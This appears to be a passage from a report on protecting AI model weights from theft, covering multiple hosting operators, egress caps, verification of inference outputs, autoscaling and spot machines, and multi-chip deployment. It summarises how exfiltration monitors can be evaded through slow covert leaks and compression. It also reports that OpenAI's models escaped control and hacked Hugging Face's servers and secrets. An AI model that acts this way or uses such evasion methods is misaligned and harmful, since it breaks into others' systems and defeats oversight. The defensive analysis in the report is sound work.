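against 1 percent for a single operator. The years add up in the same way, because a developer cannot recall a leaked file. Over five years, the single operator would have a 5 percent chance of losing the weights, and the six together a 26 percent chance.

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. The nearest thing to a published estimate comes from Habryka, who guesses there is about a 6 percent chance each year that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think stealing Claude's weights worth the risk. Split evenly, that is about 2 percent for each company. These figures cover only the decision to attempt the theft.

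### Where the simple model fails

The formula assumes that holders fail independently, which is clearly wrong for machines. If each of the 12,500 servers in the earlier example had a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the weights in a year, the formula would put the chance of at least one loss at 71 percent. But the servers run the same software, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one probably lets that intruder into all of them. Nearly all of that risk is present with the first server, and the thousandth adds only a little, such as another disk that a technician could remove or another machine that might miss an update.

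A new operator adds much more, because it brings its own staff, buildings and administrators. Part of the risk is still common to all the operators, since they may run the developer's serving software on the same kind of chip and receive the weights from the same central storage. The total depends heavily on how large that common part is:

| Assumption | Risk a year with one operator | Risk a year with six |
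|---|---|---|
| Each operator has a separate 1% risk | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Half of each operator's 1% comes from flaws they all share | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| All of each operator's 1% comes from shared flaws | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Five careful operators at 0.2% and a careless one at 5% | 0.2% (a careful one) | 5.9% |

With one careless operator, the total risk is the same as with six separate risks of 1 percent, but it is much easier to reduce. The developer could cut it to 1 percent by dropping that operator.

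Organisations do differ this much in practice. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which hackers from the US cybersecurity agency attacked two operators of critical infrastructure. They gained control of the central account systems at both, but only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Neither was an AI company, but an AI developer choosing hosts cannot easily tell from the outside which kind of organisation it is hiring.

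Attackers also choose their targets. An intelligence service with enough staff for only one operation would pick the operator with the weakest security. Five more operators as careful as the first would therefore add almost no risk, while one weaker operator would raise the risk to its own level. The formula is more accurate if the attacker has enough staff to try every operator.

Attestation shifts risk from each operator's staff to the key-management service and chip design that all the sites share. A developer that trusts both can therefore add operators with little extra risk of theft.

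### Limits on what can leave a site

A remote intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS based on input from 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation, and it is hard to send that much out unnoticed.

An egress limit, the cap on outgoing data that RAND and the SL5 Task Force both recommend, takes advantage of this. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reason in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB has left a site, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the cap as the last line of defence, behind traffic monitoring and other measures that an intruder might get past.

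The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. It therefore guards against hackers better than against a host's own employees, who account for much of the risk that a new operator adds. It also cannot protect something as short as an encryption key. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that a thief can compress the weights and send out far less data than the full weight file contains.

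A busy service needs a high cap unless it compresses its answers. Ordinary compression software shrinks text to about a third of its size. A language model can shrink text like Wikipedia articles to a tenth, because it predicts most of the words and only those it fails to predict need to be stored. The receiver needs the same model to restore the text. With this compression, a developer could lower its cap about tenfold without changing any answer.

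Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a much more drastic method. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to a large model inside, so only ten bits have to leave. The small model was Claude Haiku and the large one Claude Opus, both from an older generation. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but Opus could solve, the ten bits let Haiku correct 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

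Most of that improvement seems to have come from giving Haiku more time to think. When Haiku answered its own questions, its scores ranged from 9 percentage points lower to 4 points higher than with Opus's help. The method would suit a developer that keeps its largest model in-house and sells a smaller one, but on these results its customers would gain little from the larger model.

### Checking the answers at the boundary

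An intruder who controls a serving machine might try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check against this. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers that the software generates from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens.

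In this design, a server at the boundary logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server takes a random sample from the log, runs the prompts and answers through a trusted copy of the model, and compares the tokens. If someone has tampered with an answer, its tokens will differ from the trusted copy's.

Answers sometimes differ even when no one has tampered with them. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of additions, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could legitimately have been different. The check has to tolerate these differences, and the tolerance determines how much an intruder could hide.

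Rinberg and colleagues tested the design on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an intruder who wanted to stay undetected would have been limited to less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing traffic. For a site that sends out about 1 TB a day, the minimum time to leak a 1 TB model would rise from about one day to more than 200. That would give defenders more time to discover the intruder by other means. If they had a 1 percent chance of doing so each day, the intruder's chance of finishing would drop from 99 percent to 13 percent.

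Checking an answer takes much less computing than writing it, because the verification server reads the finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it one token at a time. The server needs to read only a sample, but it also needs a full copy of the weights, so the developer has one more machine to guard.

The results also depend on the strong assumptions that nobody has tampered with the logs or the verification server and that the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will examine. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access, so the check does not address Habryka's worry about a host whose executives control both the building and the logs. On Bedrock, where Amazon runs the serving software, Anthropic would probably need Amazon to supply the logs.

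The 2025 design scores individual tokens and leaves each developer to decide how many suspicious ones should raise an alarm. That choice is hard because an alarm that wrongly flags only one token in 10,000 would still go off about ten times in 250 answers of 400 tokens each. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) instead proposes keeping a running score across whole answers. The score rises when suspicious differences appear more often than they do in normal traffic. The alarm is set so that the chance of it ever going off by mistake stays below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the traffic stays like the traffic used for calibration.

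They tried this on four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, against two simulated attackers. The new alarm caught the weaker attacker every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never went off on normal traffic. The 2025 method, set to go off at the first token it classed as dangerous, did so on nearly every stream of normal traffic and never caught the weaker attacker. Against the better-informed attacker, the new alarm worked on some models and at some leak speeds, but it missed several slow leaks for all 250 answers.

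Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checks can limit this route but never close it, because a server has to send out answers. The leaks that the checks missed were slow, so stealing a whole model through them might take too long to be worthwhile, but they could still carry something as small as a password or key. The alarm also has to be calibrated separately for each deployment, since normal differences vary with the model, the software and the machines. A developer with six operators may have six baselines to maintain, and has to redo them whenever it updates its serving software.

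### How the total allowance grows with the number of sites

A thief who gets into every site can use every site's cap, as with the ten enclaves described earlier. On a public service, those caps must also add up to more than the cap a single site would need. A service as large as DeepSeek's was in early 2025 produces 168 billion output tokens a day, or about 670 GB of text at four bytes per token. A single site handling all of that, with half as much again in reserve for busy hours, would need a cap of about 1 TB a day.

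Now suppose the developer divides the same traffic equally among ten sites. Each sends out 67 GB a day on average, but regional demand varies more between day and night than global demand, and each site may have to take over from a neighbour that fails. If each site therefore needs a cap of three times its average, or about 200 GB a day, the total allowance is 2 TB, double the original, although customers receive the same answers. If every site kept the original cap of 1 TB, the total would be 10 TB.

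The table shows how quickly a thief with access to every site could take a 1 TB model, first without a check on the answers and then with a check that limits hidden data to 0.5 percent of the allowed traffic.

| Arrangement | Total allowance a day | Time without a check | Time with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, capped at 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day | 200 days |
| Ten sites, capped at 200 GB each | 2 TB | 12 hours | 100 days |
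| Ten sites, capped at 1 TB each | 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 20 days |

A thief who had broken into only one of the ten smaller sites would need five days without the check and 1,000 days with it. Spreading the traffic with tight caps therefore helps against a thief confined to one operator, but hurts if a flaw in the shared software opens every site. In an extreme case from the 2025 paper, 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, and the theft is over before anyone can intervene. A developer could reduce this danger by adding up the outgoing data from all its sites and slowing them together, but every operator would have to report its figures promptly and honestly.

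### What the known leaks show

The two best-known leaks of weights did not involve serving machines. In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers who had applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, an anonymous user published a model that turned out to be Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

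The Mistral leak, and apparently the LLaMA leak as well, began with someone who had legitimate access to a copy. The number of organisations that held the weights mattered more than the number of machines, which fits the view that new holders add more risk than new copies. A cap on the developers' outgoing traffic would not have helped, because the developers had sent the files out themselves. However, these cases are weak evidence about cloud hosts, because the researchers and trial customers received the weights as ordinary files and had far less to lose than a company with a contract worth billions of dollars.

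There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from a rented serving machine in 2025 or 2026. The most serious known intrusion between AI companies in that period was one of the model escapes of summer 2026 mentioned earlier. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems hacked another AI company. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers some days later.

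The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. This unauthorised access is not known to have included theft of weights, but it supports two of the points above. An intruder who gets into one server can often reach dozens more at the same company, so it makes little sense to count each server as a separate chance of theft. And if the secrets in a developer's own systems include keys to its weights, encrypting the copies at every host will not protect the weights.

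The delay in reporting the incident also matters to any developer with many hosts. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, cites a report that OpenAI took that long to tell Hugging Face whose models were responsible. If a host took ten days to tell a developer about a break-in, a thief at a site with a 1 TB daily cap and no check on its answers could have copied the whole 1 TB model ten times by then. With the check, the thief would have at most 50 GB, or 5 percent of the model.

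### AI attacks on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published evidence that break-ins are becoming much easier. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can take them over without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest range so far. The institute designed this network from an analysis of likely threats, asked specialists to review its security, and left no deliberate way in.

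Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The three OpenAI models that the institute tested did very differently:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
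| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. As recently as April, it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed against a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The network also belonged to a simulated company, not a site built to hold weights. The result does not show that an AI model could take a terabyte out through a tight egress limit.

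Even so, it weakens the most reassuring argument for using many operators, that attackers have to choose among them. Skilled human teams are scarce, so an attacker who used them might try only one host. At $168 for a typical run, an attacker with such a model could try every host, and the simple formula would describe the danger better. Each operator's risk also rises. If it doubled from 1 to 2 percent a year, the combined risk for six separate operators would rise from 5.9 to 11.4 percent, and the gap between one operator and six would widen from about 5 percentage points to about 9.

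How soon this affects real hosts depends on who can run such models without safeguards, which OpenAI's customers cannot do. In 2025, the best open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, trailed the frontier by six to ten months on the tests the AI Security Institute used. The institute has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that it may not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the most recent advances. A thief who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards immediately.

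Defenders can use the same models to attack their own networks and fix the flaws they find. A flaw in software that all the operators run has to be found and fixed only once, though each operator still has to install the fix. Flaws in an operator's own systems have to be found and fixed separately at each company, so a developer benefits most if its operators are few or very similar.

### Data that would settle the question

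Counting thefts would take too long to show whether more copies and operators mean more risk. If six operators had a combined risk of 5.9 percent a year, a developer would expect about one theft every 17 years. Three or four years without a theft would be almost as likely at an annual risk of 1 percent as at 5.9 percent.

Failed and partial break-ins are much more common. For each one, researchers would need to know which operator it affected, how far the intruder got and how long detection took. Most importantly, they would need to know whether the cause was shared among operators, such as serving software or a key service, or specific to one company, such as a bribed employee. A higher proportion of shared causes would favour developers that use many hosts over those that use few.

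Developers could also hire one team to attack all of their hosts with the same methods, as the US cybersecurity agency did with its two organisations. The results would show whether a few hosts account for most of the danger. Developers could compare each site's recorded outgoing data with its cap to see whether egress limits are tight enough to matter on a public service. Anthropic already uses such limits, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

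Companies have little reason to publish any of this, since doing so would help attackers and embarrass their partners. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS also reports that most AI companies did not have to report incidents when the study appeared. It recommends that companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. If they did so confidentially, they could estimate the risk per operator without revealing which host had failed.

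## How much autoscaling and spot capacity add to the machines holding weights

The machines that hold a model's weights can change from hour to hour. Many operators use autoscaling, which adds replicas automatically when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Some also rent spot capacity, discounted machines that the cloud company may take back at short notice. Both reduce spending on accelerators but can leave copies of the weights on machines that no longer serve the model.

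### Swings in demand and the cost of idle machines

Demand rises and falls with the working day. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) reports that requests to one production service arrived more than three times as fast at the peak as at the quietest time of the same day. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles throughout a year of traffic. Over the longer term, daily requests grew until late summer and autumn 2025, then declined into early 2026.

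Demand also jumps within seconds. *NestedFP* (2025) reports that requests to a Microsoft Azure service ranged from 31 to 98 a second within a single minute on 10 May 2024. One cause is the mix of customers. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) explains that chatbots and coding tools usually send one request or a few at a time, while a company analysing a database of text may send thousands or millions at once.

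Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers at its quietest, 3,000 at its peak and 2,000 on average. An operator that keeps 3,000 running pays for 72,000 server-hours a day and uses only 48,000. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *SkyServe*, give a price of $16.30 an hour for an AWS server with eight Nvidia A10G GPUs, a fairly modest type. At that price, the idle time would cost

24,000 × $16.30 ≈ $390,000 a day,

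or about $143 million a year.

Autoscaling avoids this cost only if new replicas start in time. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's own services, describes why this is difficult. If the autoscaler waits until demand exceeds capacity, customers wait while a replica starts, which takes five minutes in the paper's example. If it reacts sooner, a brief burst makes it start replicas that nobody needs.

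A developer that can forecast the daily peak in load can choose the machines for it in advance. This would fit RAND's SL3, with its pre-approved number of copies. *WarmServe* (2025) predicts the peak load in each five-minute window from previous days and recent traffic, with an average accuracy of 92.7 percent.

### Why a new replica starts slowly

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of serving systems, attributes slow starts mainly to loading weights from remote storage. This is true when the file is far away. Jaiswal and colleagues report that deploying a model takes about ten minutes if the region already has a copy and about two hours if the file has to come from another region. Developers keep regional copies to avoid that delay.

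When the weight file is already on the server's disk, the other startup steps can take much longer than loading it. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* measured starts of 57 to 85 seconds for models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, with loading the weights taking only 5 to 11 percent of that time. A 7-billion-parameter model took 74 seconds to start, including 7 to load its weights and 24 to compile its calculations into efficient GPU code. Starting programs and working out how much memory was free for the KV cache took most of the remaining time.

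Large models take longer to load, and the delay often comes from software rather than hardware. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Nvidia's GB300 system. Existing software took 45 to 67 seconds to load the model even from main memory, although the link to the GPUs could have carried the weights in about 1.2 seconds. The software spent nearly all of its time handling tens of thousands of separate pieces.

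Once engineers remove these other delays, start-up time depends on how far away the nearest copy is. A model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 144 GB, or 36 GB on each of four GPUs. The table shows how long loading would take at the typical hardware speeds that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give in *BLITZSCALE*.

| Location of the nearest copy | Speed per GPU (gigabits a second) | Loading time |
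|---|---|---|
| The server's own disk | 10 | 29 seconds |
| GPUs in another server | 200 | 1.4 seconds |
| The server's own main memory | 256 | 1.1 seconds |

On a fast network, a copy of the weights on a neighbouring server is almost as useful for starting a replica as one in the server's own memory. An operator with such a network can therefore start replicas quickly without leaving weights on idle servers.

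### Keeping copies close by

Earlier systems relied on local storage. In *ServerlessLLM*, Fu, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out that a server with eight GPUs can have up to 4 TB of main memory and 64 TB of fast disks, much of it unused. Their system uses this space to store models in a format that the server can read in large blocks. A scheduler estimates how soon each server could start the requested model and picks the quickest. If that server is busy with another model, the system can first move the unfinished answer to another server. It sends only the tokens, and the new server recalculates the KV cache from them.

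Fu and colleagues tested this on four servers with four GPUs each. A 30-billion-parameter model started in 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 199 seconds on Ray Serve, a widely used serving system, even when Ray Serve had a disk cache added.

For these tests, the researchers copied models onto the servers' disks until the cluster's storage was full, with more copies of the popular ones. If an operator with 10,000 servers did the same for the service in the example above, every server could end up with the weights on its disk. At the quietest hour, 1,000 servers would be answering requests and up to 9,000 others would hold dormant copies. Each copy would remain until the server needed the space, so copies of a popular model might never be deleted.

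Main memory is too small to hold every model, so an operator has to remove some copies. When Zhang and colleagues ran ServerlessLLM with a rule that deleted a model from main memory after five minutes without use, 20 to 46 percent of new replicas started on a server that had no copy in main memory. Many of these starts happened when a burst of requests required several replicas at once. An operator could avoid them by keeping more copies in memory for longer, but this would expose the weights on more servers.

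The autoscaling system BlitzScale copies the weights to new servers from GPUs that are already running the model. The new servers form a chain, and each passes the weights on while still receiving them, so loading six servers takes little longer than loading one. A new server can also start calculating with the model's first layers before the rest arrive. On a cluster of 32 GPUs, BlitzScale started six replicas of a 24-billion-parameter model in 1.2 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds when each server loaded the weights from its own main memory. In another test, it used about half the GPU time of a fixed fleet sized for peak demand while meeting the same response-time targets.

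BlitzScale needs at most one spare copy of each model in main memory across the cluster, and it releases a replica after less than a second of low demand. In the example, the number of servers holding weights would rise and fall with demand between 1,000 and 3,000, with almost no dormant copies. This is better for security than a fixed fleet, which keeps the weights on all 3,000 servers through the night.

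Newer systems are faster. FlashBoot, which Zhu and colleagues built for Nvidia racks with 72 connected GPUs, copied DeepSeek-V4-Pro from one server to eight others in 0.32 seconds, while existing software took 87 seconds. FlashBoot packs the weights into one continuous block of GPU memory. The first server then shares a 64-byte handle, a short code that lets another server's GPUs read that block directly.

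This convenience weakens security. An intruder who controlled one machine in the rack and obtained a handle might be able to copy the whole model from a neighbouring machine in under a second, so a developer could no longer assume that a compromised server is harmless if it doesn't hold the weights. An egress limit would work as before, because the intruder would still have to get the copy out of the building.

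CAIRN, the system in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, stores one copy of each model's weights in a pool of memory that every server in a cluster can read. The first server to run a model also saves the model's compiled code there, so the others do not have to compile it again. In tests with two servers and an emulated pool, models started in 11 to 21 seconds on a server that had never run them and had no copy on its disk. An operator with such a pool could stop storing weights on individual disks, though an intruder on any connected server might be able to read them from the pool.

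### Machines that the cloud company can take back

In October 2024, Mao and colleagues found that spot GPU machines cost 8 to 50 percent of the normal price. The cloud company usually gives 30 to 120 seconds' warning before reclaiming one, according to *StickyInvoc* (2026).

Miao, Shi and colleagues (2023) built SpotServe, which they describe as the first system to run language models split across several spot machines. Losing one machine normally halts all the others that hold parts of the same copy. When SpotServe receives a warning that a machine will be taken away, it plans a new division of the model among the remaining machines. Each keeps as many of its weights as possible, and the machines send one another the missing parts along with the KV cache of unfinished answers.

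The SpotServe paper recorded the availability of AWS spot machines for 12 hours and replayed two 20-minute extracts on servers with four GPUs each. SpotServe ran a 20-billion-parameter model for up to 54 percent less than ordinary machines would have cost. Average response times rose by less than 18 percent, but the slowest one percent of responses took up to 90 percent longer.

The set of machines SpotServe uses keeps changing, though it does not need many more at any one moment. SkyServe, the system by Mao and colleagues, also puts the weights in more places, because it spreads replicas over several regions and clouds and avoids those that have recently reclaimed machines. It does this because spot GPUs in one region tend to disappear together. In one of the records Mao and colleagues studied, a whole region had none available for a third of the time. SkyServe also runs a few more spot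 replicas than it needs, and starts ordinary machines when too many spot machines disappear.

SkyServe used three AWS regions in the United States and Europe in tests that lasted about 22 hours and handled 133,000 requests. It cost 43 percent less on average than ordinary machines. When it ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fewer than 1 percent of requests failed, compared with 49 to 94 percent for a system that used only spot machines in one region.

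For a service that needs four replicas, two spares would increase the number of machines holding weights from four to six. Turnover adds many more over time. Mao and colleagues estimate the number of reclaimed machines from the number in use, the length of the period and the average time before the cloud company takes one back. If six machines last 12 hours each on average, then over 30 days the cloud company would reclaim

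6 × (30 × 24 ÷ 12) = 360 machines.

Up to 366 machines would have held the weights in a month, although some might be the same physical machine rented twice. Spreading the replicas over several clouds would also add operators, which would probably matter more for confidentiality than adding hundreds of machines at one well-run operator.

*ShuntServe* (2026) extends the same approach by combining spot machines that have different types of GPU, so that a shortage of one type does not stop the service.

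Jaiswal and colleagues describe another kind of spot service, in which Microsoft rents out idle models already loaded on its own servers when internal demand falls. This does not put the weights on new machines. Outside users can send requests at a discount but do not get control of the machines. Switching a replica between internal and outside use takes about a minute, and at times a quarter of a region's replicas are on offer.

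Jaiswal and colleagues propose filling more of the quiet hours with work that can wait, such as summarising a company's documents within 24 hours. In simulations based on Microsoft's traffic, their system used 25 percent fewer GPU-hours. They assumed a trusted environment with no security rule limiting which machines may run a model. A frontier developer could still apply the idea within a fixed set of machines by selling cheap overnight processing. All 3,000 servers in the example would then hold the weights around the clock, but they would earn money at night and never pass to another customer.

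### Many models on shared machines

A company that offers hundreds of models also wastes GPUs because most of the models are rarely used. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 779 models on Alibaba Cloud. The least popular 94 percent received only 1.35 percent of the requests but took up 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs.

Several such models can share a GPU, but fewer than one might expect, because answers take a long time to generate. If requests for a model arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second, and each takes T seconds, the chance that the model is busy at any moment is

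1 − e^(−λT).

If each model receives one request every 27 seconds on average and takes 17 seconds to answer, about 47 out of 100 models would be busy at once. A system that finishes each answer before changing models therefore needs about 47 GPUs if each model fits on one.

Alibaba's Aegaeon system can switch models after any token of an answer, which lets up to seven models share a GPU. Each server keeps a cache of models in its main memory, because fetching them from remote storage at every switch would be too slow. In a trial of more than three months, Aegaeon reduced the number of GPUs needed to serve tens of models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has deployed the core technology in Model Studio, its commercial service.

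Pooling reduces the total number of machines but can increase the number that hold any particular model. Suppose the trial had 40 models and eight GPUs in each server. The 1,192 GPUs used before pooling would fill 149 servers, or about four for each model. The 213 used after pooling would fill 27. If every one of those servers cached all the models, each model's weights would be on 27 servers instead of about four, and an intruder who broke into one server could steal the weights of 40 models instead of one.

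A frontier developer would gain much less from pooling, because its main models are almost never idle. If a model receives one request a second and takes 17 seconds to answer each one, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.9999 percent that it is busy at any given moment, and a popular model receives far more requests than that. Pooling could still help with older models that a few customers continue to use.

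In more recent systems, models share hardware more closely. *RouterWise* (2026) places parts of several models on the same GPU and divides its memory and computing power among them. *SUN* (2026) lets different models use the same machines for decode, the stage in which GPUs dedicated to one model are hardest to keep busy. A developer could pool only its own models and still comply with RAND's SL3, but putting secret weights on a machine that also runs other companies' models would break SL3's ban on sharing.

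### Leftover copies on returned machines

When a cloud company takes back a machine, the weights may be in its GPU memory, main memory and built-in disks. Another copy may be on a network disk, which is separate from the server and can remain after the company takes the machine back.

The large cloud companies erase some of this automatically. According to Amazon's documentation for its EC2 cloud servers, the hypervisor sets a virtual machine's memory to zero before giving it to anyone else. Amazon also encrypts the fast built-in disks and destroys the keys when the customer's machine stops for good, which leaves the data unreadable. A developer would want the same assurance about GPU memory, where the weights are normally unencrypted. The developer would also have to delete any network disks itself.

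Keeping the weights file encrypted on disk from the start, with the key held only in memory, is safer than relying on erasing the file when a warning arrives. The encrypted file becomes useless when the machine loses power. Erasing may not finish in time. The four fast disks in the earlier loading example could read 1 TB in 40 seconds, and even if they could write as fast, overwriting the file would take longer than a 30-second warning allows. A machine can also crash without warning. Encryption does make loading somewhat slower.

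Erasure matters more when machines change hands often. Suppose the operator in the example keeps 1,000 servers permanently assigned to the model. For each daily peak, it picks another 2,000 at random from the remaining 9,000. The number that have held the weights at least once after d days is then about

1,000 + 9,000 × (1 − (7/9)^d).

By this calculation, 3,000 servers have held the weights after one day, about 8,450 after a week and about 9,730 after two weeks. The fixed fleet would stay at 3,000. Over two weeks, autoscaling with random assignment therefore more than triples the number of machines that have held the weights, even though fewer hold them at any given moment.

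These past copies matter only if erasure sometimes fails. The operator releases 2,000 servers every day, so if one erasure in 1,000 failed, two servers a day would go to other customers with the weights still on them. The developer could avoid most of this risk by asking for the same 2,000 servers every evening, but that might cost more because the operator would have less freedom to place other customers' work.

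The same problem arises when a company leaves a whole rented building, as Anthropic may one day leave SpaceX's. This happens less often but involves far more servers at once.

### Evidence about frontier developers

Nearly all of these measurements come from research prototypes or from services running models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers who test with Llama or OPT don't need to worry about leftover copies of the weights. The results show how fast and cheap such systems can be, but not whether a company with secret weights uses them.

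Available evidence suggests that frontier developers mostly reserve their capacity. In 2024, Mao and colleagues wrote that the industry had not adopted spot machines for serving. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines, so releasing reserved servers at night would save it little. It would do better to give them other work, such as training or research, and reload the weights in the morning.

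Anthropic spent heavily on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which shows that it does not reserve everything years ahead. But this spending is poor evidence that it uses spot machines. The short-term capacity cost more than multi-year contracts, whereas spot machines are cheap because the customer may lose them at any moment. Anthropic probably rented large blocks of machines for weeks or months.

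Even a large reservation may not cover every peak. Xiang and colleagues show that bursts of requests for one of Alibaba's most popular models, which has 270 billion parameters, exceeded the capacity reserved for it on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs. A developer can then rent extra machines for a short time, called burst capacity, or make customers wait. Anthropic capped usage in early 2026, which shows it was willing to ration, but not whether it also rented machines by the hour.

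Developers could settle the question by publishing a few figures. One is the share of serving hours that ran on machines the operator could reclaim within a day, a month or a year, with training counted separately. Another is the number of different servers that received the weights in a month, divided by the largest number that held them at once. This ratio would be 1 for a fixed fleet and about 3.3 for the service with random assignment. A developer that uses attestation could calculate the ratio from its key service's records, which list every machine that received a key. It could also publish the number of returned machines for which it had no confirmation of erasure. An attacker could not learn where the weights are from any of these figures.

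## Whether running on four kinds of chip multiplies what must be secured

Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and uses its own software to assign work among them, as Forlini reports from the company's prospectus. Each kind of chip has its own software, network and defences against the people who run the machine. A developer that uses all four has to secure all four, because any of them can hold a complete copy of the weights.

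### Why developers use several kinds of chip

Price is one reason, though most of the public figures come from companies that sell the chips. AMD calculates that Helios, its rack-sized system of MI455X GPUs, produces up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*. In a related speed comparison, AMD compared its own model of Helios with Nvidia's published model of the rival system, without running the two racks side by side.

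Amazon says Decart, an AI video company, generated frames four times faster on Trainium3 at half the cost of GPUs. Live video is a different job from answering questions, so a language model might save more or less. For its Bedrock service, Amazon claims over five times as many output tokens per megawatt from Trainium3 as from Trainium2 (AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025)). That matters to a company short of electricity, but it doesn't show how the chip compares with Nvidia's.

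In an analysis of Google's seventh-generation TPU, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its fleet of accelerators because its suppliers feared losing business to Google. OpenAI had not yet deployed any TPUs, so it gained this bargaining power without putting its weights on another kind of chip. A developer probably couldn't keep doing this indefinitely, because suppliers will eventually question whether it can really switch.

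The third reason is supply. Google projects shipments of 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and 10 million in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips can't use any of them, even if it faces a long wait for GPUs. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including other leading AI developers.

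### What changes from one chip to another

Amazon and Google both advertise that developers can bring models written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, to their chips with little or no rewriting. But almost everything beneath the model's own code differs from one kind of chip to another. The table compares one recent chip of each kind. The number of chips is the minimum needed to hold the 1 TB model from earlier examples, not counting the KV cache.

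| | Nvidia B200 | AMD MI455X | Google TPU 8tx | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 183 GB | 432 GB | 216 GB | 144 GB |
| Chips to hold 1 TB | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Main software | CUDA | ROCm | XLA | Neuron |
| Links between chips | NVLink | UALoE | Boardfly | NeuronLink |
| Host system | Intel or AMD processors | AMD processors | AMD processors | Amazon's Nitro |

The weights take a different form on each chip. Engineers have to cut the model into pieces that fit each chip's memory, and they may have to round the weights differently for each chip. The MI455X, for example, can calculate directly with MXFP4, a four-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. A chip without circuits for that format needs another version of the model. If a developer prepares these versions in advance to save loading time, its central storage holds several complete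 versions of the model instead of one.

A compiler then translates the model's calculations into instructions for one kind of chip. Google publishes much of its XLA compiler, but SemiAnalysis wrote that the TPU-specific part and the software that runs compiled programs were still closed. Closed code falls short of the openly inspectable code that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for a protected program.

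Each chip also has a driver, through which the server controls it, and firmware, the basic software inside the chip. Both have extensive privileges and need updates on the maker's schedule. Nvidia documents how its GPUs switch off debugging tools, but a developer with four kinds of chip also has to find the equivalent tools on the other three and check that they are off.

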